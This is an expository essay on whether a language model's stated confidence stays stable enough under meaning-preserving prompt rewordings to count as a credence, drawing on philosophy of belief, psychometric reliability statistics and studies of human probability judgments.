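# How Stable Must a Language Model's Confidence Be to Count as a Credence?

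## Credences, model confidence and irrelevant prompt changes

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Users often want to know how sure the model is of an answer, and the simplest way to find out is to ask it. Researchers commonly treat the reply as a sign of the model's credence, or degree of belief, in that answer. But the reply tends to shift when the same question is worded differently, and a large enough shift casts doubt on whether the model has a degree of belief at all.

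In an invented example, a user asks a model, "How likely is it that the Danube is longer than the Dnieper?", and it answers 87%. It answers 71% to "What is the probability that the Dnieper is shorter than the Danube?", 80% to "Give the chance, in percent, that the Danube is the longer of the two rivers", and 62% to "As a percentage, how probable is it that the Danube exceeds the Dnieper in length?" All four prompts concern the same fact, and none contains a hint about it. The answers average 75%, with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. The model's credence could be 75%, with the answers scattered around it, or something vaguer, such as "probably, but not certainly". Or the model may have no attitude to the matter, in which case 75% is only the average of its responses to four strings of text.

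### What a credence is

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, usually put on a scale from 0 to 1. In *The Cognitive Science of Credence*, Jackson says her credence is about 0.8 that she will go to the gym later in the day and about 0.9999 that the sun will rise tomorrow. She believes both, but she is more confident of the sunrise. A credence attaches to a sentence's meaning, not its wording. "The Danube is longer than the Dnieper" and "the Dnieper is shorter than the Danube" mean the same thing, so on the usual view a credence in one is a credence in the other. Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning is therefore a sensible test of whether a model's confidence counts as a credence.

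Early writers tied credence closely to action. On the betting interpretation, which Jackson sets out, your credence in a proposition is *n* if you would buy or sell, for *n* units of value, a bet that pays 1 unit if the proposition is true and nothing otherwise. Someone who will pay 80 cents for a one-dollar bet on rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. Eriksson and Hájek objected with the case of a Zen monk who believes that Mount Everest stands across the valley but is indifferent among all outcomes, and so has no reason to bet on anything. Partly because of such cases, many epistemologists now think of credences as ordinary confidence, which in actual people can be vague and even incoherent. A standard that demanded one exact, perfectly rational number would cast doubt on human credences as well as those of models, so the standard must allow some variation.

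Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, distinguish two readings of "credence". On the mentalist reading, a credence is a psychologically real state that combines with the agent's desires to help cause its actions. On the behaviourist reading, common in microeconomics, a credence is a construct derived from choices. The statistician Leonard Savage proved that if an agent's preferences meet certain consistency conditions, such as preferring A to C whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, the agent can be described as maximising expected utility relative to a unique set of credences. For the behaviourist, having those credences just means fitting that description.

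Keeling and Street argue that scientists who attribute credences to models need the mentalist reading. A behaviourist would cite a record of consistent choices, but these scientists cite the percentages a model reports or how often it repeats an answer. They also want to understand how the model processes a question, and a construct that causes nothing inside the model cannot explain that. The two readings can still inform each other. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), by Yamin and colleagues, tests whether a nearly rational agent could have a model's stated probabilities as its real beliefs and still make the same choices as the model. If no such agent is possible, the mentalist also has reason to doubt that the stated numbers drive the choices.

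### Whether models have credences

Keeling and Street defend three claims. One is that scientists who attribute credences to models generally mean it literally. The attributions cannot be shorthand for a model's next-word probabilities, because scientists also attribute credences about films and logic. They also don't seem to be shorthand for useful numbers that engineers can extract. An engineer may want only calibration, which means that about 80% of the statements a model rates at 80% turn out true. But several of the researchers whom Keeling and Street quote want honest models, and warn that a model could be calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person. This warning makes sense only if a model's confidence is distinct from its reports.

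This holds for the work Keeling and Street cite, but less well for the field as a whole. *Confidence over Time* (2026), for example, defines confidence estimation as predicting the probability that a specific response is correct. A researcher with that aim can treat spread as a source of error without taking a view on belief. Keeling and Street allow for such exceptions.

They are more cautious about whether models have credences at all, arguing that this is plausible but that the evidence is inconclusive. The most promising argument for model credences is an inference to the best explanation. A model that can find its way around an environment described in text may do so because it has internal states that correspond to degrees of confidence about that environment. But statistical patterns in language might also explain this ability. Researchers have also trained small classifiers to predict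 from a model's internal activity, better than chance, whether a statement is true. This shows that the activity contains information about truth, but not that the model has beliefs, let alone degrees of belief.

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) are more willing to attribute credences, though not to every model. They take a belief to be a state that is defective if it is false. The internal states of a model trained only to predict text are defective when they predict text badly, whether or not they are true, so such a model arguably has no beliefs. Further training that rewards truthful answers can make truth a standard for those states. For models that have beliefs, they propose using next-word probabilities to measure how strong those beliefs are.

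Newer evidence strengthens the case that the most capable models have credences. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) treated belief as a hidden quantity that each reply reflects with some noise. Smolin and Wilder gave each model 16 prompts about each of several hundred cases, some asking for a probability and most for a decision. They then tested whether one number per case, inferred from some of the replies, predicted the others. It predicted them well for the strongest models and much less well for weaker ones. Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything. Their finding is close to what a behaviourist asks for. A mentalist will note that a shared internal state is one natural explanation of the finding, but the experiment did not look for such a state.

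Finally, Keeling and Street claim that even if models have credences, current measurement methods may not track them, so scientists' attributions of particular credences could be generally false.

### How researchers read confidence from a model

*Stated confidence* is the confidence a model reports when asked, either as a percentage or as a verbal hedge such as "fairly sure". *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compares these two as separate signals. Keeling and Street object that a model draws its report at random from several it could have given, so a single report cannot directly reveal a credence.

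One can instead measure confidence by *agreement among repeated answers*. If a model names David Fincher in 95 of 100 replies when asked who directed *Fight Club*, this method puts its confidence at 95%. The proportion depends partly on temperature and other sampling settings, which the user chooses. Even with neutral settings, the method assumes that how often a model gives an answer matches how strongly the model believes that answer. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, call this assumption sampling faithfulness and observe that researchers usually leave it unstated.

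*Token-based confidence* comes from the probabilities the model gives to its possible next tokens, the words and word pieces it works with. In a common version the researcher asks whether a statement is true or false and computes

P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)).

These probabilities belong to tokens, whereas a credence belongs to a proposition, and Keeling and Street find no satisfactory rule for deriving the credence from the probabilities. Adding the probabilities of "yes", "sure" and "absolutely" helps a little. But if the model gives 70% to "yes" and 12% to "probably", it is unclear how to combine the 12% with the degree of confidence that "probably" already expresses. They also note that "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" can produce different probabilities. Basing a rule on just one of the two questions would be arbitrary.

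Finally, researchers train *probes*, small classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. This avoids relying on the model's choice of words, but what a probe measures depends on whether researchers trained it to predict truth, correctness or something else. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) trains probes to predict whether a model's repeated answers will disagree.

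If all these methods measure the same state, their results should correlate. In five small models from the Qwen2.5 family, Ghosh and colleagues found that stated confidence had almost no correlation with the other signals (0.086, where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking). Answer agreement and probes correlated moderately, but this is expected because the probes were trained to predict answer agreement. The result may not hold for stronger models. Smolin and Wilder found that in the best models they tested, a single stated probability recovered over 90% of the predictive power of the belief they inferred from the full set of replies.

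### Irrelevant changes and three kinds of variation

An irrelevant prompt change is a change of wording, layout or answer format that provides no evidence about the proposition. Wording that does provide evidence, such as "the Danube, Europe's second-longest river", may properly change a credence, and this does not count as instability.

Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, give the idea a formal shape. Let *f* be a method of estimating confidence, *x* a question, *y* the model's answer, and *t* and *t′* any two prompts with the same meaning. The method is robust if

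|*f*(*y*, *x*, *t*) − *f*(*y*, *x*, *t′*)| ≤ ε.

The definition requires a tolerance ε but does not specify its size. The right value depends on what the confidence score is for. A value that suits an engineer who wants reliable warnings may be wrong for a philosopher who wants to attribute a belief to the model.

Confidence can vary in three ways that are easy to run together.

- **Repeating the identical prompt.** The text stays the same and the answer changes, because the model picks its words partly at random. A model that reasons in writing before it answers may also reason differently each time.
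- **Rewording the prompt.** The meaning and the answer format stay the same while the phrasing or layout changes, as in the river example.
- **Changing the answer format.** The model gives its confidence in another form. Ghosh and colleagues used a whole number from 0 to 100, a choice among five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a decision to answer or pass, with 1 point for a correct answer, a loss of 2 for a wrong one and nothing for a pass.

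The effect of rewording a prompt is hard to isolate without first accounting for how much the answers vary when the same prompt is repeated. The four river answers have a standard deviation of about 11 points, and so a variance of 118. Suppose that repeating any one wording gives a standard deviation of 8 points, and so a variance of 64. If repetition and rewording contribute independently, rewording accounts for the remaining variance of 54, or a standard deviation of about 7 points. Xia and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing scores only across prompts that led to equivalent answers and having the model always choose its most probable next token, which removes the randomness.

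Replies in different formats must also be converted to a common scale before they can be compared. Under the scoring rule just described, the expected score from answering with confidence *p* is *p* − 2(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above two-thirds. A pass therefore suggests a confidence below two-thirds, but only if the model interpreted the rule correctly and chose its reply to maximize its score. Disagreement between formats might arise because one of these conditions fails, so it is weaker evidence against a settled credence than the same amount of disagreement between rewordings.

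### A poor instrument or no settled attitude

A model's stated confidence may vary across prompts for two reasons. The model may have a settled degree of belief that the prompts measure badly, or it may have none and produce a new number each time from whatever the wording brings up. Similarly, four thermometer readings taken in one room may differ because the thermometer is bad or because the room has no single temperature.

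Political scientists have argued over these diagnoses for sixty years. In 1964, Philip Converse noticed that many people changed their answers to policy questions so much between interviews that they seemed to have no real opinions. Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, estimated how much error vague questions introduced and attributed nearly all of the inconsistency to the questions rather than the respondents. *Measuring Issue Preferences* (1990), which used data from five rounds of interviews, reports evidence for both interpretations and concludes that neither is adequate alone.

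The dispute has lasted because random error in measuring an opinion looks just like randomness in the opinion. Freeder, Lenz and Turney (2019), in *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"*, explain that averaging over several questions does not settle it, because averaging reduces noise from any source. They instead compared the stability of different people's answers to the same questions. In an American survey of 1972–76, respondents who knew where the presidential candidates stood on four economic issues gave very similar answers four years apart, with a correlation of 0.88. Among those who placed the candidates wrongly on all four issues, the correlation was 0.36, even after averaging. Freeder and colleagues concluded that most of the instability lay in the opinions. A defender of Achen might reply that the same question can be vaguer to someone who follows politics less, but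 that seems unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

The lesson applies fairly directly to models. Averaging a model's answers over a thousand wordings of the river question would give a very steady number whether or not the model had a settled view. Using the same set of wordings for many propositions would be more informative. If the answers vary widely across wordings for rivers but not for, say, the ages of cathedrals, the wordings alone don't explain the difference. The propositions compared must have similar average confidence, because answers near 0% or 100% have little room to vary.

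Matta and colleagues point out that when a model's confidence scores break the rules of probability, either the model's beliefs are incoherent or the method doesn't report them faithfully, or both. They test the method by rewording the prompts. If the scores hold steady across paraphrases but still break the rules, they blame the beliefs, and if the scores change, they blame the method. The second inference is less secure because they define a credence from the start as something that paraphrase cannot change. A model whose internal state really did shift with the wording would therefore fail their test in the same way as a model whose state was steady but badly measured.

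For some purposes, it hardly matters whether the measure is bad or the model has no settled attitude to measure. Matta and colleagues observe that either fault rules out uses that need a coherent probability. But a bad measure is worth improving if the model has a settled attitude that a better one could find. If the model has none, as the philosopher Norby argues is true even of people, a better measure will only describe more exactly how the model responds to wording.

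## How repeatability is measured and what the usual thresholds mean

Since the early twentieth century, psychologists have used tests that give the same person a slightly different score each time. They have standard formulas for measuring how repeatable the scores are, and conventional thresholds for how repeatable they should be. The formulas can be applied to a model's confidence without much trouble, but the thresholds are less useful because whether a model passes depends heavily on which propositions the researcher asks about.

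### True scores and errors

Classical test theory treats an observed score *X* as the sum of a true score *T* and an error *E*:

*X* = *T* + *E*

Here *X* could be the confidence a model states, on one occasion, that the Danube is longer than the Dnieper. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, explain that *T* is the average of the scores over all the replications that the researcher would accept as equivalent. The errors therefore average zero. If they are also unrelated to the true scores, then across a set of people or propositions the variances add up, and reliability is the share of the total that comes from true scores:

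reliability = variance of *T* / (variance of *T* + variance of *E*)

A true score is an average, and it changes if the researcher changes what counts as a replication. The word "true" is a little misleading, because Lee and Harris reject the idea that a true score is the real quantity behind the observed ones. The 75% average of the four river answers estimates a true score in this sense, whether or not the model has a settled attitude to rivers.

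Reliability has no units. The standard error of measurement puts the error back on the original scale:

standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − reliability)

where SD is the standard deviation of the observed scores. If a model's confidences across many propositions have a standard deviation of 25 points and a reliability of 0.84, the standard error is 25 × 0.4, or 10 points. When the errors come from irrelevant prompt changes, this is the typical spread for a single proposition.

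### Fresh runs and rewordings

Researchers can't observe *T* or *E* directly, so they estimate reliability from at least two readings of each thing they measure. They either give the same test twice (test-retest reliability) or give two versions built to the same specification (parallel-forms reliability). Under the classical assumptions, the correlation between the two sets of scores equals the reliability.

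Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, applies both ideas to language models. A retest is a fresh run of the identical prompt with the same settings, and a parallel form is a prompt with the same meaning but different words. People may remember their first answers when they are retested, but a model in a new session normally has no record of its earlier ones. Model retests have other problems, because the provider may update the model between runs, or intermediate software may store a reply and return it again, which would make the model look perfectly repeatable.

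Both tests are still needed at temperature zero, where the model always picks its most probable next token. Lin notes that replies can still vary because of hardware rounding and changes on the provider's side. Even a model that answered 87% to the first river prompt a thousand times in a row might answer 62% to the fourth.

Lee and Harris warn against treating the two kinds of reliability as interchangeable, because each includes different sources of error. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) provides an example of the first kind. Models predicted the survey answers of 340 people, ten times each from the same prompt. On one question, repeatability, measured by the intraclass correlation described below, was 0.60 for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.98 for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini's score shows that its answers hardly changed when the prompt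 stayed the same, but not whether they would change if the prompt were reworded.

Changes of answer format fit the scheme less well. Parallel forms should have the same mean and standard deviation, and there is no reason to expect a percentage and a choice among five verbal labels to match in this way. The scale affects people's answers too. *Measurement Errors in Probability Judgments* (1996) compared people's answers on a scale from 0 to 100 with their answers on two seven-point rating scales. Answers on the three scales correlated highly, but the probability scale had more random error and more systematic error specific to the method.

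### Correlation and agreement

Suppose one wording gives confidences of 30, 45, 60 and 75% in four propositions, and another gives 50, 65, 80 and 95%. The correlation between the two sets is exactly 1, even though every confidence is 20 points higher under the second wording. The shift doesn't affect a researcher who only wants to rank the propositions, but someone who acts whenever confidence exceeds 70% would act on one proposition under the first wording and two under the second.

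A correlation alone does not show whether confidence scores stayed the same. *Look It Up* (2025) asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet for confidence scores on 100 queries, using two instructions with the same meaning. The scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.88, with and without web search. The models therefore ranked their answers similarly under both instructions, but the correlations would be the same if one instruction had raised every score by ten points.

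Uniform shifts occur in practice. Curley and Golden (1996), in *Improved test-retest reliability criteria as applied to probability assessments*, recommended testing people's repeated probability judgments directly for shifts in the average and in the variance. In their data, shifts in the average were about 2.5 times as likely as shifts in the variance and went in no consistent direction.

Intraclass correlations estimate the reliability ratio from two or more readings of each item. Koo and Li (2016), in *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, distinguish ten forms. The main choice here is between consistency and absolute agreement. Only the absolute-agreement form counts a uniform shift between readings as error. For the four propositions above, consistency is 1 and absolute agreement is about 0.65. Koo and Li recommend absolute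 agreement for all test-retest studies. Calculating both is still useful, because a consistency figure above the agreement figure indicates systematic bias, as Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019) show in *Intraclass correlation*.

### Where the thresholds come from

The best-known threshold is a reliability of 0.70, which researchers usually credit to Jum Nunnally's 1978 textbook on psychological measurement. But Lance, Butts and Michels (2006) point out in *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria* that Nunnally set different levels for different uses. He accepted 0.70 in the early stages of research, where it saves time and effort, and thought 0.80 adequate for basic research. Where important decisions depend on a particular person's score, he set 0.90 as the minimum and 0.95 as the desirable standard. Lance and colleagues found 40 articles in eleven journals that cited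 the book for the 0.70 cutoff, and 26 of them did so for basic or applied research, where Nunnally had recommended a higher level.

The difference between 0.80 and 0.90 follows from what error does in each setting. In research on groups, error mainly weakens correlations:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

If two measures each have a reliability of 0.80, a true correlation of 0.50 appears as 0.40. A researcher can allow for this or collect more data, but a person who fails an examination because of an inaccurate score can do neither. Nunnally noted that even at a reliability of 0.90, the standard error of measurement is almost a third of the standard deviation of the scores.

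*Conceptions of Reliability Revisited* (2015) calls it misguided to judge a test suitable for individuals because its reliability exceeds 0.80 or 0.90. That judgment requires the standard error of measurement. The objection applies directly to models because a question about the Danube concerns one proposition, just as a diagnosis concerns one patient.

For the intraclass correlation, Koo and Li suggest calling values below 0.5 poor, from 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, from 0.75 to 0.9 good, and above 0.9 excellent. They also say there are no standard values for acceptable reliability. They advise using at least 30 varied items and applying the labels to the confidence interval instead of the single estimate. An estimate of 0.93 with an interval from 0.88 to 0.97 would therefore be "good to excellent".

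Other researchers use different thresholds. *Treatment and Management of Anaplastic Thyroid Carcinoma*, an appraisal of clinical guidelines, counts any value above 0.74 as excellent, so it would rate 0.80 as excellent, while Koo and Li would rate it only as good. The correlation of 0.60 that Ghosh and colleagues required across answer formats is also a convention, and none of these thresholds comes from a theory of what a credence is.

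The labels can also make agreement sound better than it is. Suppose confidences vary across propositions with a standard deviation of 25 points, and one wording always produces a confidence 20 points higher than the other, with no other error. The absolute-agreement figure is then about 0.76, which falls in Koo and Li's band for good reliability.

### The same noise can pass or fail

Imagine a model whose stated confidence has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.087 on the scale from 0 to 1, whatever the proposition. A researcher tests it on a broad set of propositions, from near-certain to very doubtful, where the true confidences have a standard deviation of 0.25:

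0.25² / (0.25² + 0.087²) = 0.0625 / 0.0701 ≈ 0.89

A second researcher uses a narrow set of close calls, where the true confidences have a standard deviation of only 0.05:

0.05² / (0.05² + 0.087²) = 0.0025 / 0.0101 ≈ 0.25

The model and its noise are the same in both studies, but one researcher reports good reliability, just short of Nunnally's minimum for individual decisions, and the other reports that the measure is hopeless. The standard error of measurement is 0.087 in both studies.

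Turning the formula round gives the largest noise that each threshold allows.

| Required reliability | Largest noise SD, broad set (true SD 0.25) | Largest noise SD, narrow set (true SD 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.164 | 0.033 |
| 0.80 | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| 0.90 | 0.083 | 0.017 |
| 0.95 | 0.057 | 0.011 |

If every proposition had the same spread as the invented river answers, about 0.11, the model would meet the 0.80 threshold on the broad set of propositions but miss even the 0.70 threshold on the narrow set. Deriving a tolerance for credence from Nunnally's thresholds would therefore require choosing a set of propositions first, and the idea of a credence about the Danube's length gives no basis for choosing one.

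This effect appears in *Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2025), which had Gemini 2.5 Pro score 57 medical treatment plans twice, at temperature zero, as low, medium or high on several criteria. For the harm that a wrong plan could cause, the two scores matched in 88% of cases, but the intraclass correlation was 0.16. For conformity with clinical guidelines, the scores matched in 84% of cases and the intraclass correlation was 0.83. The correlation for harm was low because 52 of the 57 plans fell in the top category, which left almost no true variation to detect. *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) describes a closely related result in psychology, where a task that affects nearly everyone to the same degree gives very dependable group results but measures differences between people poorly.

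A high coefficient can mislead in the other direction. Suppose that 99 propositions out of 100 have a spread of 0.02, while confidence about the Danube has a spread of 0.30. If the true confidences have a standard deviation of 0.25, the reliability of the whole set is 0.98. A researcher who relied on that figure would wrongly conclude that the model's confidence is steady for every proposition, including the one about the Danube.

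A reliability coefficient therefore describes a set of propositions and cannot show whether a model has a credence in any one of them. The conditional standard error of measurement, a statistic from test theory, is more relevant. It is the standard deviation of repeated scores for one test taker or at one score level, and Lee and Harris think their field has paid it too little attention. For a model, it is the spread of the confidence reported for a single proposition, which a researcher can estimate directly by asking about that proposition many times in many wordings.

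Some studies report the average gap between two readings instead of a standard deviation. If the noise is normal, independent and equally large in both readings, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2 times the noise SD, and so

mean absolute difference = (2/√π) × SD ≈ 1.13 × SD

Noise of 0.087 thus corresponds to an average gap of about 0.098, or ten percentage points. The conversion is only approximate for confidence, because people and models tend to give round numbers and cannot go below 0% or above 100%. A uniform shift between the two readings would also widen the gap, so the formula would overstate the noise.

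### Dividing the variance among its sources

Classical theory puts all error into a single term. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, splits it up. If a researcher asks about every proposition in every wording, several times each, then each stated confidence is the sum of an overall average and four effects:

confidence = average + proposition + wording + (proposition × wording) + residual

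The proposition effect is the variation the researcher wants to measure. The wording effect is a shift that a phrasing produces equally for every proposition. The interaction is a shift that depends on both the phrasing and the proposition, as when a phrasing raises confidence in a claim about the Danube but lowers it for one about the age of a cathedral. The residual is the variation between runs of the same prompt, plus anything the other terms leave out.

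The interaction is the hardest term to deal with for someone who wants to attribute credences, because no single correction removes it. A uniform shift may only reflect how the model uses the percentage scale under one phrasing, and the researcher can subtract it, as with a thermometer that always reads two degrees high.

The river answers had a variance of 118, of which the earlier example assigned 64 to repetition and 54 to rewording. With one proposition it is impossible to divide the 54 any further. Suppose that data on many propositions, with a true variance of 625, show that 20 of it is a uniform shift and 34 is interaction. There are then two coefficients for a single reading. The generalizability coefficient counts only the errors that can reorder propositions, and the dependability coefficient counts uniform shifts as well:

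generalizability = 625 / (625 + 34 + 64) ≈ 0.86

dependability = 625 / (625 + 20 + 34 + 64) ≈ 0.84

A researcher who repeated only one wording would get (625 + 34) / (625 + 34 + 64), or about 0.91. The interaction is the same on every run of that wording, so it is counted as real variation among the propositions. Averaging across wordings also raises the generalizability coefficient more than averaging across runs. Four runs of one wording raise it to 0.93, while one run of each of four wordings raises it to 0.96.

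The calculation requires more than one run of each prompt. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of benchmarks scored by models, used three runs because the highest-order interaction cannot be distinguished from noise with only one.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) works through a larger example in which three models rate 120 written requests under four wordings of the same instructions. Repeated runs of a single model and wording agree at about 0.93, but a single rating has a generalizability coefficient of 0.74 and a dependability coefficient of 0.67. Using five runs instead of one raises the generalizability coefficient only to 0.78. Kishore simulated the data from variances chosen in advance, so the figures illustrate the method and are not evidence about any actual model. Both coefficients also count disagreement between models as error, but that disagreement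 is irrelevant to whether one model has a credence. With the model held fixed, the same variances give a generalizability coefficient of about 0.84.

Kishore also built a bias into the data by making the simulated models give higher ratings to longer requests. The bias was common to all the wordings, so it increased the apparent true variance, and neither the reliability figures nor the comparison with human raters revealed it. Similarly, a model's confidence ratings could be highly reliable even if the model was more confident about famous rivers than obscure ones regardless of the evidence.

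Studies of real models disagree about how much prompts matter, largely because they vary different things. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three models judge the safety of 141 replies. The choice of judge accounted for 44% of the variance in the average rating. Prompt wording accounted for under 0.5% through effects shared by all the judges and another 12% through effects that differed between them. Averaging cancels most of the noise in individual ratings, so the small shared effect of wording does not show that single ratings are steady.

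In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), by contrast, prompts explained 36% of the variance in the originality of what models wrote. But those prompts included personas and format restrictions. These are supposed to change the output, so they do not count as irrelevant prompt changes.

Researchers also disagree about which prompts to treat as versions of one another. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) treats a plain prompt and one that asks for step-by-step reasoning as two samples from the same range of methods. Messing would keep them separate because switching from one to the other may change what the researcher is measuring. Messing's caution seems right for confidence, since a model that works through the lengths of the two rivers before answering may have better grounds for its answer than one that answers immediately.

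The methods in these studies would also work for dividing up the variance in a model's confidence in propositions, though none of the studies does this. Kishore recommends using six to ten wordings and having two experts confirm beforehand that they are equivalent. Asking about each of a varied set of propositions at least three times in each wording would separate shifts that a wording causes across all propositions from shifts that depend on the proposition, and both from random noise. The researcher could then report the spread for each proposition alongside the coefficient for the set.

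## How far people repeat their own probability judgments

People also give different probabilities when they answer the same question twice, yet philosophers and psychologists usually credit them with degrees of belief. Human variation is therefore a possible standard for how much a model's answers may vary, though its size depends a good deal on the question, the answer scale and the time between answers. Most experiments also keep the wording fixed, so they don't measure the effect of rewording.

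### Repeated judgments in three formats

*An evaluation of the reliability of probability judgments across response modes* (Whitcomb, Önkal and colleagues, 1993) tested how reliably people judge probabilities over time and in different answer formats. People expressed their confidence as numbers, as pie diagrams, where the slice size shows the probability, and as odds, where 3 to 1 means 0.75. Nobody had yet studied the subject comprehensively. Unlike earlier researchers, Whitcomb and colleagues designed their experiment to separate systematic changes, such as the effects of practice, from random ones.

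They found people reliable in all three formats by every measure they used. That finding alone cannot serve as a tolerance for models, because it sets no limit on how many points an answer may move.

People's probabilities also fell slightly during the experiment. Whitcomb and colleagues linked this to a decline in overconfidence, so some of the change may have been an improvement, even though it would count as inconsistency on a retest. The downward direction may be specific to this experiment, since Curley and Golden found no consistent direction in their data. They did find that people's answers tended to become less variable over the early sessions, which suggests that people take time to get used to a probability scale.

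An answer scale can hide a change of mind. Suppose a researcher asks people whether the Danube or the Dnieper is longer, and how confident they are in their answer, on a scale from 50% to 100%. A student picks the Danube with 60% confidence in one session and the Dnieper with 60% confidence in the next. Her confidence in the Danube has fallen from 60% to 40%, but a researcher who compares only the percentages she reported will see no change.

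### Professional judgment and longer gaps

Ashton (2000) reviewed studies in which professionals judged the same realistic cases from their own fields twice. The fields were medicine and psychology, meteorology, personnel management, and business. Some studies repeated cases within a session, and others repeated the task days or months later. Average reliability differed between the two designs and between fields. The studies varied so much in method and quality that Ashton called knowledge of the subject "quite meager".

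A later review has more data but covers only policy-capturing studies, in which people judge many described cases, such as job candidates, and researchers work out how much weight they gave each feature. *A test-retest reliability generalization meta-analysis of judgments via the policy-capturing technique* (Zhu, Tomassetti and colleagues, 2022) found an average retest reliability of 0.78. Only 164 of the 955 studies reported a figure, and researchers may be more likely to publish a high figure than a low one. Most of the judgments were probably not probabilities, so 0.78 describes the repeatability of human judgment in general better than that of credence.

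How closely people repeat their judgments can depend heavily on the time between readings. *Consistency within change* (2024) examined confidence ratings in a prediction game. The ratings had an internal consistency above 0.9 within a session, but their reliability across time was mostly moderate, with intraclass correlations of 0.48 and above. Over longer periods, the evidence on experts can be too thin to use. In *Application and Evaluation of an Expert Judgment Elicitation Procedure for Correlations*, three experts repeated a set of estimates after about four and a half months. The intraclass correlation was 0.22, with an interval from −0.27 to 1.00, so the result is compatible with anything from no repeatability to perfect repeatability.

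### Three answers in one sitting

If people answer the same question several times within an hour, their knowledge has little chance to change. *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments* (Sundh, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) analysed four experiments of this kind with 323 participants, most of them students. Each participant went through a set of 40 or 60 questions three times, in shuffled order, typing a number from 0 to 100 for each. Three experiments asked about the weather on a random day in England. The fourth asked about future events, such as whether Joe Biden would win a second term.

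The answers varied most when their average was near 0.5 and least when it was near 0 or 1. Sundh and colleagues fitted this pattern with a simple equation, where *m* is a person's average answer to a question:

variance = *a* + *b* × *m*(1 − *m*)

In the first experiment, *a* was −0.026 and *b* was 0.372. At *m* = 0.5, the variance is therefore −0.026 + 0.372 × 0.25 = 0.067, which means a standard deviation of about 0.26. The same calculation for the other experiments and for higher averages gives these standard deviations:

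| Average answer | Weather, first experiment | Weather, second | Weather, third | Future events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

These numbers are large enough that someone whose answers average 50%, with a standard deviation of 18 points, will quite often say 35% on one occasion and 65% on another. But the median standard deviation was at most 10 points in every experiment, well below most of the values in the table. This is probably because many answers lay near the ends of the scale and because a minority of very unsteady answers raises the average variance without moving the median.

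Some of the unsteadiness may have nothing to do with credence. Many questions were awkward, such as how likely frost is given that it is not icy, and each participant gave 120 or 180 answers in 30 to 40 minutes. A tired participant who overlooks "not" can answer 80% instead of 20%. Sundh and colleagues accept that misunderstandings and typing errors add variance.

But such slips do not easily explain why the variance peaks in the middle. Sundh and colleagues simulated judgments with random noise of 0.1 and cut off any value below 0 or above 1. The variance stayed flat over most of the scale and dropped only near the ends. They infer that the variation arises while people are forming a judgment, perhaps because people rely on a few remembered or imagined examples. The peak isn't always at 0.5. *Capturing Asymmetric Bias in Probability Judgements* (Tee, Sundh and colleagues, 2024) reports five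 experiments on dice rolls in which variability was greatest for judgments below 0.5.

A standard for models based on human judgments should therefore depend on the average confidence. A spread of 0.15 would be ordinary for a person whose answers average 50%, but about twice the usual spread for one whose answers average 90%.

### Two surveys, two wordings

Surveys of expectations come closer to an irrelevant prompt change, because different surveys often ask about the same event in different ways. *Test-Retest Reliability of Subjective Survival Expectations* (De Bresser, 2016) compared two surveys of the same Dutch panel, taken a median of one week apart. One asked respondents how likely they were to "live to" a certain age, on a scale from 0 to 100. The other asked how likely they were to "attain (at least)" that age, on a scale from 0 to 10, after 14 questions about health and habits.

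Only about a fifth of the answers matched exactly. Some mismatches were inevitable because the second survey allowed only 11 answers. But even when de Bresser allowed for the rounding that each scale required, only 24 to 37% of the pairs were consistent, depending on the target age. Under the most generous assumptions about rounding, where an answer of 100% could mean anything above 50%, 61 to 77% were consistent.

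The correlations between the surveys were 0.53 to 0.68. Each was calculated across people answering one question, so they are not comparable with the correlation of a model's confidence across many propositions. The standard deviation of the noise in each answer is more useful here. It is about 0.13 to 0.17, based on the correlations and the variation in each survey's answers, if both surveys were equally noisy. This excludes any shift in the average answer between surveys. For the target ages of 85 and 90, average answers were about ten percentage points higher on the 11-point scale.

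De Bresser attributes the disagreements to measurement error, because they were just as common among respondents who reported the same level of health in both surveys. This makes it less likely that people changed their minds after bad news from a doctor. But people who invented a number each time would produce the same result, so it doesn't show that respondents had a settled probability of reaching 85. De Bresser's analysis of all of each respondent's answers together gives better evidence that something about each person is stable, because the lasting differences between people correlated at 0.8 to 0.9 across the surveys. Still, a person can be steadily optimistic about a long life without having a steady credence in reaching any particular age.

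Rewording can also shift people's answers in a consistent direction. De Bresser cites two studies in which people's answers implied a lower life expectancy when they were asked for the chance that they would "die by" an age than when asked for the chance that they would "live to" it. The two chances should add up to 100%, so both wordings should imply the same life expectancy. People therefore fail this test of rewording too, at least for their own survival.

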